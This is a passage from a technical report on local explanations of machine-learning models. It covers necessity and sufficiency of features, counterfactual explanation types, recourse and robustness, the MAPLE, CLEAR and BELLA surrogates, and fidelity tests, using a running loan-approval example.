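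Mothilal and colleagues used this relation to test the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it alone reverses the decision, and sufficient to the extent that the decision stays the same when all the others change. For 200 random inputs from each of three datasets on income and credit, they tried to generate up to eight counterfactual examples per input with DiCE and with the method of Wachter and colleagues. They measure necessity as the share of attempts that succeed when only that feature can change, and sufficiency as the drop in the success rate when it has to stay fixed.

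On German-Credit, which has 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three features from LIME and SHAP was never above 50% and often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always reversed the decision. The sufficiency of each top feature was close to zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income, because both search methods found other ways to reverse the decision. LendingClub was a partial exception. LIME ranked the loan grade, which the lending company assigns, first for 98% of the inputs. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual example, but its sufficiency with DiCE was below 20%.

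These numbers make LIME and SHAP look worse than they are. On German-Credit, the comparison is between changing one feature and changing any of the 17 outside the top three, and some change among those 17 will almost always cross the decision boundary. Higher-ranked features were also generally more necessary, so the rankings were informative. However, the results do show that a user cannot infer from a high rank that a feature must change, or that changing it will be enough. Even changing all of the top three together did not always produce the requested examples.

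The rankings can also highlight different features. Mothilal and colleagues scored features by how often DiCE changed them. On German-Credit, LIME ranked the two highest-scoring features 13th and 18th. In a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, DiCE highlighted the nurses' triage data, LIME the patients' main complaints and SHAP demographic data. An analyst who used only one of these methods would have got a very different picture of the model depending on which one they used.

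Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two terms as probabilities. For a condition c and an outcome y,

sufficiency = the probability of y among inputs that satisfy c

necessity = the probability of c among inputs with outcome y.

An anchor's precision is its sufficiency. A counterfactual example is the smallest change whose sufficiency for the opposite outcome is high enough. A Shapley value is an average of the gains in sufficiency from adding a feature to each set it can join. This averaging is one reason the value is hard to turn into a statement about any particular set.

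The necessity score measures how much a rule leaves out. The rule "at most 20,000 and at most three years" has a sufficiency of 100%, but it covers only 27% of the past applicants whom the lender refused. Widening the rule to five years lowers its sufficiency to 97% and raises its necessity to 43%. Watson and colleagues therefore built LENS, which returns a list of sufficient conditions and the share of cases that the list covers. A regulator who wants to know why the lender refuses people needs such a list, because a single rule could describe an unusual reason for refusal.

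Readers have to check which meaning of "necessary" an author uses. Watson and colleagues invent a bank that approves 15 of 100 applicants, 5 with a degree and 10 without. By their definition, the necessity of a degree for approval is one third, the share of approved applicants who have one. The bank also refuses 80% of applicants without a degree, and a common alternative definition would treat that figure as the degree's necessity. They argue that the 80% measures how far the lack of a degree is sufficient for refusal. Mothilal and colleagues' necessity is closer to the alternative definition, since it measures whether a change reverses the decision.

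### Five types of counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations differ in how much they guarantee. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties that a method for producing these explanations might have, determine which can occur together, and prove that the possible methods produce five types of explanation. A necessary reason names values in x0 whose absence would change the decision, while a sufficient reason names values whose presence would change it.

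The theory assumes that every feature has a limited number of values. In this example, an applicant earns 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 and has been in the job for two, three or four years. Of the nine possible applicants, the lender accepts the three who earn 30,000 and the one who earns 20,000 and has four years in the job, written (2, 4). The table shows what each type of explanation means for the refused applicant (2, 3).

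| Type | Meaning | For the applicant (2, 3) | Exists for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that all refused applicants share | None | No |
| Sceptical necessary | Values of x0 that lead to a loan whenever others replace them and the rest stays the same | None | No |
| Global sufficient | Values that guarantee a loan to everyone who has them | Income of 30,000; or income of 20,000 with four years | Yes |
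| Sceptical sufficient | The same guarantee, using only values that x0 lacks | Income of 30,000 | No |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that secure a loan for x0 | Income of 30,000; or four years | Yes |

Four years in the job is only a credulous reason because it works for this applicant but not for everybody. Someone who has four years in the job but earns 10,000 scores 6. An income of 30,000 is a sceptical reason because it works for everybody. A user who wants to apply an explanation to other people needs to know which kind of reason it gives.

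Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous reasons, so the usual counterfactual example is of the type with the weakest guarantee. These methods include those that look for the closest input with a different decision and those that change as few features as possible. Two earlier methods produce global necessary reasons, and the remaining three types are new.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of properties are impossible. One of them requires a method to always return an explanation, use only values that x0 lacks, and guarantee a different decision for everyone who has those values. If nobody in the example could earn 30,000, the only accepted applicant would be (2, 4). "Four years" would not guarantee acceptance, because people who earn 10,000 would still be rejected, and no other value that x0 lacks would guarantee it either. Existing methods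 do not provide the guarantee. To provide it, a method would have to return nothing in such cases or include x0's own income in the explanation.

An explanation method also cannot always name some of the applicant's own values and guarantee that changing them to anything else will change the decision. In the example, an income of 20,000 could change to 10,000, which does not help. The guarantee does hold on a hot day for a model that sends people to the beach only on hot days, because any temperature other than "hot" changes the decision.

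Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better where they exist, because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on psychological findings that people prefer short explanations, but did not test it with users. A refused applicant might well prefer a longer statement that includes the income to aim for.

The same paper analyses how long it takes to compute these explanations, assuming that features have only two values and the model is a known logical formula. Checking that a proposed change reverses the decision then takes only one run of the model. Checking that no closer change would do so is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking the guarantee in a global or sceptical sufficient reason is also co-NP-complete.

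Finding an explanation is harder than checking that a change works. It is NP-hard for four of the five types of explanation, and so is finding the closest example. A satisfiability solver can find an explanation of any of those four types with at most one call per feature, but this limit does not apply to finding the closest example or the one with the fewest changes. The fifth type, the sceptical sufficient reason, takes only one run of the model, on the input with every value reversed. If that input gets the same decision as x0, no such reason exists. This method does not work when features can have more than two values.

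These are worst-case results, and Amgoud and Cooper note that some of the tasks can be done quickly for decision trees and for models whose output only rises as each feature increases. The lender's formula is of the second kind. For other models, a company that claims to have found "the smallest change" may have found only the smallest one in its search.

### Changes to the input and changes in the world

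All these guarantees concern the model's inputs, but changing one fact about a person can change others. As in the earlier example of a job change, an applicant who moved to a new employer to earn 24,000 would have zero years there and would score only 4.8. Mothilal and colleagues treat features as independent and leave the connections between them to later work.

A method can account for them by restricting its search. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, give each person a set of inputs they could reach. The set can exclude changes to features such as age group or place of birth, allow a feature to move in only one direction, or limit how many features change. It can also require some features to change together, as a causal model of the person's situation might predict. If the set for the refused applicant contained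 (2.4, 0) but not (2.4, 3), a search would no longer recommend a job change that makes the score worse.

Watson and colleagues also allow for personal preferences. In their example, Anne could get a loan either by saving more or by getting a degree. She has just started a new job and could reach the savings target within a year, so she ranks that option first. No general measure of distance would account for these circumstances.

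Amgoud and Cooper observe that even a credulous reason may not exist when a method cannot alter features that the person is unable to change. In that case, nothing the applicant can do would change the decision. Knowing this may be valuable to a regulator even if it does not help the applicant.

The lender may also have retrained its model on newer data by the time the applicant has waited for a fourth year. If its threshold had risen to 12.5, neither (2.4, 3) nor (2, 4) would get the loan. The closest counterfactual example is especially fragile because it lies exactly on the old boundary, so some methods look for an example with a region around it in which the decision stays the same. Such an example usually requires a larger change from the applicant. A lender could avoid that by promising to honour the explanation for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

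### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema and colleagues prove that no method can always give nearly identical advice to people with nearly identical records if it must also give everyone a way to improve their outcome. Their theorem covers attributions, which assign a number to each feature, and counterfactual examples, since the difference between the example and x0 also gives a number for each feature.

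An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points from x0 towards some input that the person can reach and that would satisfy them. The person can reach inputs within a distance δ of x0, subject to any restrictions. Only the direction of the attribution matters, and it can point towards any input that meets these conditions. If there is no such input, the attribution can be anything. An attribution is robust if it is continuous, so that a small enough change in x0 never makes it jump.

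There is always a continuous model for which no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and robust. This theorem holds for any δ above zero and any measure of satisfaction that depends only on the model's outputs, as long as some change in output would satisfy a person who is not already satisfied.

Fokkema and colleagues show how the conflict arises with the example of a website that checks profile pictures. The site accepts a picture if the person is clearly lighter or clearly darker than the background. Suppose the difference in brightness has to be at least 10 units, and users can change it by up to 12. If the person is 5 units darker than the background, the user has to darken them by another 5, because lightening them would take 15. If the person is 5 units lighter, the user has to lighten them. As a picture changes gradually from the first case to the second, a continuous attribution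 has to go from negative to positive and pass through zero. At zero it gives no direction, although the user of that picture could succeed by going either way.

Every method must therefore fail either to provide recourse or to be robust on some models. Counterfactual examples that minimise the distance from x0 always provide recourse where it exists, so their advice must sometimes change abruptly after a small change in the input. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of x0, is provably robust, so it must sometimes point users towards changes that don't help. Fokkema and colleagues also construct cases in which LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail to provide recourse.

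Linear models avoid the theorem's conflict, and Fokkema and colleagues give conditions under which other models do too. The lender's formula also avoids it if the applicant can change both features freely, because the accepted applicants form a region without dents. Everyone outside that region has a single nearest point on its edge, and that point moves gradually as the person's income and years change. In the picture example, the conflict arises because the user is between two separate accepted regions. For people who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues describe exactly which models cause the conflict.

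Another option is to return a set of attributions instead of a single one, as Fokkema and colleagues suggest. The user with the borderline picture would then learn that either lightening or darkening it would work.

Advice probably does not always need to be robust in this sense, either. If one user succeeds by darkening a picture and another by lightening a nearly identical one, the different advice harms neither. The requirement makes more sense when the two changes differ greatly in difficulty, for instance if one applicant has to wait a month and a very similar one has to raise their income by 10,000.

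## How do methods designed for both properties work?

With a linear equation in income and years, the refused applicant can enter a colleague's values to estimate the colleague's score. The applicant can also set the score to 12 and solve for the income or the years that would secure the loan. A rule gives a decision but no score, and a counterfactual example covers only one input.

Fitting such an equation doesn't require the lender's formula, only the scores of some similar applicants. Suppose the applicant (2, 3) knows the scores of the four neighbours in the table. The two who earn 30,000 average 15 points and the two who earn 10,000 average 5, so the score rises by 5 points per 10,000 of income. The two with four years in the job average 12 points and the two with two years average 8, so it rises by 2 points per year. All four together average 10. Because the neighbours are evenly spaced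 around the applicant, these averages give the least-squares plane, which has the smallest sum of squared errors:

g(i, y) = 10 + 5(i − 2) + 2(y − 3)

| Neighbour (i, y) | Lender's score | Equation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 4) | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| (3, 2) | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| (3, 4) | 18 | 17 | −1 |

This is the same plane that the gradient gave earlier. The squared errors add up to 4, and the squared differences between the scores and their average add up to 120, so R² is 1 − 4/120, or about 0.97.

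If the applicant keeps three years in the job, 10 + 5(i − 2) = 12 gives i = 2.4, and the lender's formula also gives 2.4 × 5 = 12. But some other solutions to the equation fail. An income of 28,000 with two years in the job also gives 12, but the lender's score is 2.8 × 4 = 11.2. Users who can run the model should therefore check each solution. Others could aim for 13 points, because the equation is never off by more than 1 point between the four neighbours.

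MAPLE, CLEAR and BELLA all fit equations of this kind, but they choose the neighbours differently.

### Neighbours from a random forest

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduced MAPLE, which uses a random forest to decide which inputs are similar. Each tree in the forest sorts inputs into groups called leaves using a series of questions, such as whether income is above 25,000.

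1. MAPLE trains the forest to predict the black-box model's outputs on the training data.
2. In each tree, it finds the leaf that contains x0 and divides a weight of 1 equally among the training inputs in that leaf. An input's final weight is its average over all the trees.
3. It ranks the features by how much the trees' first splits on them reduce the variation in the outputs, and keeps the best ones.
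4. It fits a linear equation in those features to the weighted training inputs.

Suppose the forest has two trees, and the refused applicant shares a leaf with four past applicants in the first tree and with ten in the second. A past applicant in both leaves gets a weight of (1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175. One only in the larger leaf gets 0.05, and one in neither gets 0.

An ordinary distance would treat applicants with different numbers of credit cards as dissimilar even if the lender's model ignored credit cards. A forest is unlikely to split on a feature that doesn't affect the output, so these applicants can still share a leaf. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses MAPLE to illustrate that choosing a neighbourhood involves an assumption about which inputs can stand in for nearby counterfactuals, and isn't purely a matter of geometry. However, a user can't easily tell whether a colleague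 belongs to a neighbourhood defined by hundreds of trees. Plumb and colleagues suggest using the weights to judge whether the explanation for one input applies to another.

MAPLE can also make predictions itself. If the lender scored everyone with MAPLE, the refused applicant's equation would give exactly the lender's score. But MAPLE fits a new equation for each input, so the applicant's equation could still give the wrong score for a colleague. Plumb et al. test for this by measuring an equation's error at random points near x0. MAPLE's errors were smaller than LIME's in most of their comparisons, but not all.

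### Fitting the equation up to the boundary

MAPLE's neighbours may all be far from the inputs where the decision changes. CLEAR, a method by White and d'Avila Garcez for explaining classifications, searches for those inputs first.

1. For each feature, CLEAR changes that feature in small steps, with the others fixed, until the model's decision changes. For the refused applicant, it would find an income of 24,000 and four years in the job.
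2. It generates 50,000 random inputs and records the model's output for each.
3. It keeps about 200 of them. It takes the ones closest to x0 in equal numbers from three bands of predicted probability, so that they extend from x0 to just beyond the boundary.
4. It fits a regression equation that must give the model's output at x0. The equation can include squares and products of features.
5. It solves the equation for each feature's boundary value and compares the result with the value from step 1. The absolute difference is the fidelity error.
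6. The user can then change the settings, such as the number of terms, and repeat the process. CLEAR can also add the boundary inputs from step 1 to the sample, with ten times the weight of the others.

In one of White and d'Avila Garcez's examples, a neural network gives a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes, and the patient's glucose level, G, is 0.537 on a standardised scale. With blood pressure fixed, CLEAR's equation puts the boundary where

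1.73G − 0.31G² − 0.04 = 0.

The relevant solution is about 0.025, so glucose would have to fall by 0.512. The direct search on the network gives a fall of 0.557, which makes the fidelity error 0.045.

White and d'Avila Garcez tested CLEAR on five datasets, using a support vector machine for the iris data and neural networks for the others. They explained 100 test inputs per dataset and repeated each experiment 20 times with new random samples. They scored fidelity as the percentage of boundary estimates with a fidelity error below 0.25, excluding changes that would take a feature outside its range in the training data. For LIME, they switched off binning and calculated boundary values from its equations.

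| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column favors CLEAR because the boundary inputs used to score its equation also help fit it. Without them, CLEAR averages 62% and LIME 20%. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that LIME wasn't designed for this task, but defend the comparison by arguing that a satisfactory explanation has to be counterfactual.

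The results also show that a good fit does not guarantee accurate boundary estimates. On the credit card data, LIME's equations had an average R² of about 0.7 and classified over 94% of the test inputs correctly, but only 12% of their boundary estimates were close enough. In one run on the income data, in which CLEAR's equation did not have to pass through x0, R² averaged 0.97 and 98% of the classifications were correct, but only 59% of the boundary estimates were close enough.

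CLEAR's score also misses some errors, because it tests changes to only one feature at a time. The plane for the loan is wrong only when income and years both change, so its fidelity error would be zero. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest that future versions add counterfactuals with several changed features to the sample.

Accuracy also requires long equations. CLEAR's score on the income data fell from 80% to 35% when equations were limited to eight terms instead of 14. CLEAR lets the user shorten an equation and see how much fidelity is lost, or fill in the values of features they don't want to change. Filling in these values leaves only glucose and body mass index in one diabetes equation.

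### A neighbourhood of real data points

CLEAR and LIME fit their equations to randomly generated inputs, some of which may describe people who couldn't exist. BELLA fits its equation only to the inputs and recorded outputs in an existing dataset, without running the model. It can therefore explain any numerical column in a table, including house prices that no model produced.

BELLA first measures the distance from x0 to every other data point. Numerical features contribute their absolute difference after rescaling, and yes-or-no features contribute 1 if they differ. The distance between two categories, such as occupations, depends on how much their members differ on other features. If 80% of teachers and 30% of students own their homes, the distance between the two occupations for home ownership is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

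BELLA then sorts the data by distance and fits an equation to the nearest points, starting with at least twice as many points as there are features. It enlarges the neighbourhood step by step until it includes the whole dataset, and measures the quality of each equation by

ℜ = 1 − δ/μ.

Here δ is the mean squared error, and μ is the average squared difference when every prediction is paired with every actual output. For the four loan neighbours, δ is 1 and μ is 59, so ℜ is about 0.98.

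A small neighbourhood can have a high ℜ by luck. BELLA therefore chooses the neighbourhood for which a cautious version of ℜ is highest:

1 − (δ + t × s/√n)/μ,

where s is the standard deviation of the squared errors, n is the number of points and t is a factor from the t-distribution, about 2 in large samples. Four times as many points halve the added margin if s stays the same. A slightly less accurate equation can therefore win if it covers many more cases.

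To fit each equation, BELLA first removes any feature if the others account for at least 90% of its variation. It then uses the lasso to select among the remaining features, as LIME can, and refits the selected features' coefficients by ordinary least squares because the lasso makes them too small. BELLA sets the strength of the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting an equation to four fifths of the neighbourhood and testing it on the rest. It divides the data into consecutive slices to form these fifths, whereas many programs assign points to them at random. No step in BELLA is random, so the same data always give the same equation, although that equation can still be wrong.

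This procedure produced the equation that gave $557 for the phone company's customer. In the latest version of the paper, the equation has a minus sign before the text-message term, where the earlier calculation had a plus. With the minus sign, the customer's value would be about $1,181. Readers can therefore spot the apparent misprint by doing the sum, a check that a ranking of features would not have allowed.

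### How BELLA finds a change

Instead of solving its equation to find a change, BELLA starts from data points whose outputs are within 5% of the target and fits a new equation around each of them. It then gives x0 that data point's values for the features in the new equation, and leaves the other features as they are. Among the resulting inputs, it chooses the one that minimises

distance(x0, data point) + distance(x0, changed input) / number of changed features.

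The last term is the average change per feature, which favours small changes to many features. Radulovic and colleagues prefer these because a large change to a single feature may be impossible for the person to make. However, the formula can also favour a pointless change. Changing one feature by 1 adds 1 to the total, but changing a second feature by 0.2 as well reduces this to 1.2/2 = 0.6. BELLA also has no list of features that people can't change, so it could still recommend becoming ten years younger, as Radulovic and colleagues acknowledge.

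The BELLA paper describes its counterfactuals as real examples, but the changed input is often a mixture of two records. Suppose BELLA found a past applicant (3, 2), who scores 12, and the equation around that person included only income. The refused applicant's changed input would then take its income from the past applicant and keep its own second value, giving (3, 3), which scores 15 and may not match anybody in the data. The user would have to run the model to check whether such a mixture reaches the target.

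Radulovic and colleagues note that any method that produces a linear equation could replace BELLA in this search. They classify MAPLE as verifiable but not counterfactual because it doesn't return any changes. By their account, adding this search to MAPLE would make it counterfactual too.

### BELLA's results

The latest version of the BELLA paper adds MAPLE to the comparison with LIME and SHAP. Radulovic and colleagues used 12 datasets with 167 to 21,262 records and 4 to 81 features. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset and explained the predictions for a random 10% of the records. They set LIME to use as many features as BELLA did. The table gives averages for the neural networks.

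| Measure | LIME | SHAP | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, as a share of the output's range | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of training data covered | 3.8% | 0% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Share of features used | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Robustness (1 = identical for close inputs) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Median time in seconds | 2.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

BELLA's results are mixed, although Radulovic and colleagues conclude that it beats the other methods on nearly all their criteria. MAPLE had a smaller error than BELLA on all 12 datasets. On the largest, the superconductor dataset, MAPLE's error was 1.05 and BELLA's was 14.24. MAPLE also covered more data than BELLA on three datasets, and LIME was more robust on two. BELLA needed 242 seconds per explanation on the superconductor data, compared with 22 for LIME. The results for random forests were similar.

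BELLA covers more cases with fewer features, but coverage here means the share of the data used to fit the equation, not the share that the equation predicts well. On a wind dataset, BELLA's neighbourhood was always the whole training set. Every case then gets almost the same equation, which explains the robustness of 0.99 there but also means that the explanation is no longer local. The reported errors are measured at x0, as SHAP's error of zero shows, so they don't measure how well the equations work for neighbours.

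Radulovic and colleagues also applied BELLA to linear regression models, whose five most important features they could identify directly. BELLA's explanations included 85% of these features on average. A perfect method would include all of them, since one linear equation describes such a model for every input.

BELLA's counterfactual results are its weakest. Radulovic and colleagues set targets that were 30% of the output's range above or below the model's prediction, then measured how far the new prediction was from the target after BELLA's changes to the input. The average error was 0.14 of the range for neural networks and 0.18 for random forests. Leaving the input unchanged would give an error of 0.30, so BELLA's changes missed the target by about half the intended distance. They describe these errors as lower than or comparable to those of LIME's ordinary explanations, but for neural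 networks BELLA's errors were higher on eight of the 12 datasets.

### Other tests and newer equations

MAPLE does less well in independent research. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that are sums of separate parts, so they knew what each part contributed to every output. They compared these contributions with the ones in the explanations on four real datasets. MAPLE's explanations were less accurate than LIME's for six of the seven models, and SHAP's were by far the most accurate for all seven. All the methods got worse as the researchers added interactions to artificial models.

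This test penalises some equations that would give a user the right answer, because Carmichael and Scheirer calculate a feature's contribution in MAPLE as its coefficient times its value. For the earlier applicant with two credit cards, the correct rate of −1 would count as a contribution of −2 instead of 3. The test therefore shows how well a method divides up an output more reliably than how well it predicts the effect of a change.

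Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found the more basic problem that neither MAPLE nor LIME produced equations that use at most k features and give exactly the model's output at x0. MAPLE always used too many features and often gave the wrong output at x0. LIME kept to the feature limit but systematically gave the wrong output. Koriche and colleagues' own method meets both conditions by construction.

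Such an equation can give the correct value at x0 and still be wrong for similar inputs. In one of Koriche and colleagues' invented examples, a borrower pays 8% interest. Each feature in the equation is a condition that counts as +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. The coefficient is −0.03 for having a low debt ratio, which the borrower has, and −0.11 for having a credit history of at least ten years, which the borrower lacks. This gives −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08, the correct rate. But for a similar borrower with a long credit history, the equation gives −0.03 − 0.11 = −0.14, or an interest rate of −14%. Koriche and colleagues prove a limit on one kind of error, but only for inputs to which the equation gives the same value as it gives x0, so the limit does not cover changes that are meant to alter the output.

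Other researchers have changed the form of the equation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the straight line with regression splines, which can bend at certain feature values. The splines' errors were 32% lower on average than those of the local methods they were compared with. A user can still calculate a value from a spline, but solving for a target takes longer because each piece has its own equation.

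Two further methods address coverage. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small set of equations from many local ones that can be used to predict outputs for new inputs. ILLUME, the method in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), trains one surrogate for the whole model but lets its feature weights vary from input to input. With either method, a user who wants to know about a neighbour has to find out which equation or weights apply to it.

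### Where the equations mislead

When features rise and fall together, many equations can fit equally well. Suppose the only known neighbours are (1, 2) and (3, 4), who score 4 and 18, and the equation has to give the refused applicant 10 points. Each neighbour differs from the applicant by the same amount in income as in years, so their scores determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 7. Coefficients of 5 and 2, 7 and 0, or 0 and 7 would all fit equally well.

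An applicant who receives the coefficients 7 and 0 would conclude that an income of about 22,900 is enough for a loan, but the lender's score at that income is less than 11.5. With 0 and 7, the applicant would expect to succeed after waiting less than four months, but would then score only about 10.6. BELLA removes features that the others predict, but this doesn't solve the problem, because dropping years from the equation gives exactly the coefficients 7 and 0. All these equations work equally well for people whose income and years rise together, so correlation harms predictions about such neighbours less than it harms advice about changing one feature.

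Sparse data cause a different problem. BELLA needs at least 162 points for a dataset with 81 features, however far away they are. In the loan example, suppose the nearest past applicants were (6, 3), (6, 5), (8, 3) and (8, 5). The plane through the middle of their scores is

42 + 6(i − 7) + 7(y − 4).

It gives the refused applicant 5 points instead of 10, and values another year at 7 points instead of 2. CLEAR can avoid this by generating inputs close to x0 and running the model on them, although some of these inputs may be unrealistic.

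Solving for a target score can also give an input outside the neighbourhood. Suppose a larger loan required 30 points. The plane around the refused applicant gives an income of 70,000 with half a year in the job a score of 10 + 25 − 5 = 30, which would be enough, but the lender's score would be 7 × 2.5 = 17.5. To prevent such errors, the explanation could state limits for each feature, and the user could reject any solution outside them. BELLA reports how many cases its equation covers, but the user would also need the distance to the farthest of these cases to know whether a changed input is still within the neighbourhood.

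Radulovic and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations can miss complicated interactions and that users may mistake a local explanation for a general one. They propose teaching users about these limits before they use the method. Printing the limits beside the equation would probably be more reliable.

### Starting with a readable model

These problems arise because the equation and the model are different functions. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude, as Rudin does, that in high-stakes settings people should prefer models they can read directly. With an additive model, for example, a user can look up each feature's contribution on its curve, add the contributions to get the exact output, and follow one curve until the total reaches the threshold. The model has both properties for every input, without a surrogate or neighbourhood.

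Additive models also make proofs easier. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) discuss neural additive models, in which a small neural network computes each curve. For these models, the number of solver checks needed to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that letting even small groups of features interact can make this number grow exponentially. They recover much of the speed by requiring the groups to overlap little, or by using a stricter guarantee that lets them check each group separately.

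Leaving out interactions can cause large errors. For the past applicants, the best additive approximation of the lender's formula is 6i + 5y − 20. Its error is (i − 5)(y − 4), which is 3 points for the refused applicant and 16 for someone with an income of 90,000 and eight years in the job. Refaeli and colleagues report that their models with interactions were much more accurate than standard neural additive models on nine benchmarks.

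Sometimes changing the scale removes the interaction. The logarithm of the lender's score is log i + log(y + 2), so an additive model of the logarithm would be exact. Some datasets may hardly need a complex model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors and compares them with simple models that learn directly from the data. The predictor based on SHAP came close to the black-box model with a score of 0.895, and an ordinary linear model scored 0.883. A company with such a dataset could use the linear model and give every customer the equation.

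MAPLE and BELLA could make the predictions themselves, which Radulovic and colleagues leave to future work. The equation at x0 would then be exact, but people would still need to know how far it applies, because their neighbours could have different equations. Only someone who builds or buys the model can choose any of these options. The refused applicant can't replace the lender's formula, but could still fit an equation to the scores of four similar people.

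## How can anyone test whether an explanation holds for neighbouring inputs?

The refused applicant's equation, 5i + 2y − 6, came within one point of the lender's score for all four neighbours. Testing it on a fifth requires comparing its result with the lender's score for that person. A regulator who can run the lender's model can do this for any income and any number of years. Applicants who know only their own scores have to pool them, which helps only if some of them are similar enough to the refused applicant.

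### Neighbourhood fidelity

Anyone who can run the model can perform the basic test, which measures the explanation's fidelity across a stated neighbourhood instead of at x0 alone (neighbourhood fidelity). The tester draws inputs from the neighbourhood, compares the model's output for each one with the explanation's value, and summarises the results, usually as a root mean squared error or, for classes, a rate of agreement.

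The result depends on which inputs the tester draws. The equation's error is (i − 2)(y − 3), so if income and years vary independently around the applicant's values, the root mean squared error is the product of the standard deviations of i and y. For inputs spread evenly over incomes within 5,000 of the applicant's and years within one, the error is 0.17 points. If the tester uses a normal distribution centred on the applicant and as widely spread as past applicants, both standard deviations are 2.3 and the error is 5.3 points. Nearly a fifth of the sampled incomes would then be negative, so part of that error comes from impossible applicants.

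A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test inputs were sampled. The sampling rule can also favour one method over another, because an explanation usually scores well on the kind of sample it was fitted to.

### The right value, and changes that work

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a Python package that scores local linear explanations in several ways. Its fidelity score is 1 if the explanation and the model agree on the class of every sampled input. LEAF samples these inputs from a wide normal distribution, as LIME does. According to the paper, this could favour LIME.

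A second score, local concordance, concerns only x0:

local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x0) − g(x0)|).

Here f is the model, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and g is the explanation, limited to the K features the user sees. Exact Shapley values add up to the model's output only if the user sees all of them, so SHAP can also get a lower score here.

Prescriptivity tests a change calculated from the explanation. LEAF finds x′, the input closest to x0 at which the explanation's value reaches the decision threshold, and runs the model there:

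prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C).

With the usual threshold of 0.5, C is also 0.5. A score of 1 means the model's output at x′ is exactly on the threshold, as the explanation predicted.

In the loan example, the nearest point at which 5i + 2y − 6 reaches 12 is an income of about 23,400 with seven more weeks in the job. The lender's score there is 12.05, so the change works. To test SHAP, LEAF converts SHAP's shares into rates. For the reference applicant (4, 4), these are the earlier 5.5 and 3. The nearest point is then an income of 22,800 with eight more weeks in the job, but the change fails because the lender's score there is only 11.75.

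LEAF subtracts points whether the model's output is above or below the threshold. For the applicant, a score slightly above 12 is harmless, but one slightly below it means a second refusal. A user who wants advice therefore also needs to know how often the suggested change leads to the better decision.

In LEAF's main example, a random forest uses ten features, mostly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. It gives one person a probability of 0.72. LIME and SHAP each explain this prediction 50 times, using four features.

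| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity in the sampled neighbourhood | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Prescriptivity | Lower | Higher |
| Same four features in every run | No | Yes |

LIME's concordance of 0.78 corresponds to an average error of 0.22, which could move the predicted 0.72 to 0.50, where the class changes. SHAP's four largest shares and its base value add up to 0.67, which is much closer to the prediction. SHAP also gave better guidance on changing the prediction, although its fidelity was only half of LIME's. Fidelity covers a wide cloud of inputs, while prescriptivity depends on a single point that may be quite close to x0, so an explanation can guide one change well even if it is inaccurate for most neighbours.

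The wider tests covered six kinds of model and four datasets with 10 to 279 features, using 100 inputs each. On the caffeine data, both methods gave reliable changes for linear and logistic models, which a person could have read directly, and SHAP did moderately well for random forests. Neither method gave reliable changes for nearest-neighbour models, neural networks or support vector machines, however many features the explanation included. These three kinds of model were the most accurate, classifying 83% to 93% of new cases correctly, compared with 58% to 59% for the linear and logistic models.

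SHAP had no advantage in stability on the other three datasets. When a dataset has more than 11 features, the software estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. SHAP's explanations then varied between runs, and their concordance fell.

These scores require an equation, but *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for explanations that only name the important features. The tester looks for the smallest change to the named features alone that reverses the decision. The score is the share of inputs for which such a change exists, divided by the average size of the change. An explanation that names income would score 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the refused applicant, and one that names years would score 1. If a year counted only as much as 3,000 of income, the explanation that names years would score higher, at 3.3. The test shows whether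 changing the named features can reverse the decision, but an explanation can pass even if it doesn't include how far the user would need to change them.

### How far an explanation reaches

The tests so far start from a neighbourhood that the tester has chosen. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from the error that the user will accept and look for the largest neighbourhood that meets it. They define fidelity at a single input as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| and search for the largest w such that

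1 − |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ θ for every x whose features all lie within w of x0's.

They call the resulting box a trust region. This is the closeness condition from the start of the report with e = 1 − θ, except that the method computes the bounds.

1. The method picks a box around x0, draws random inputs from it and runs the model on them.
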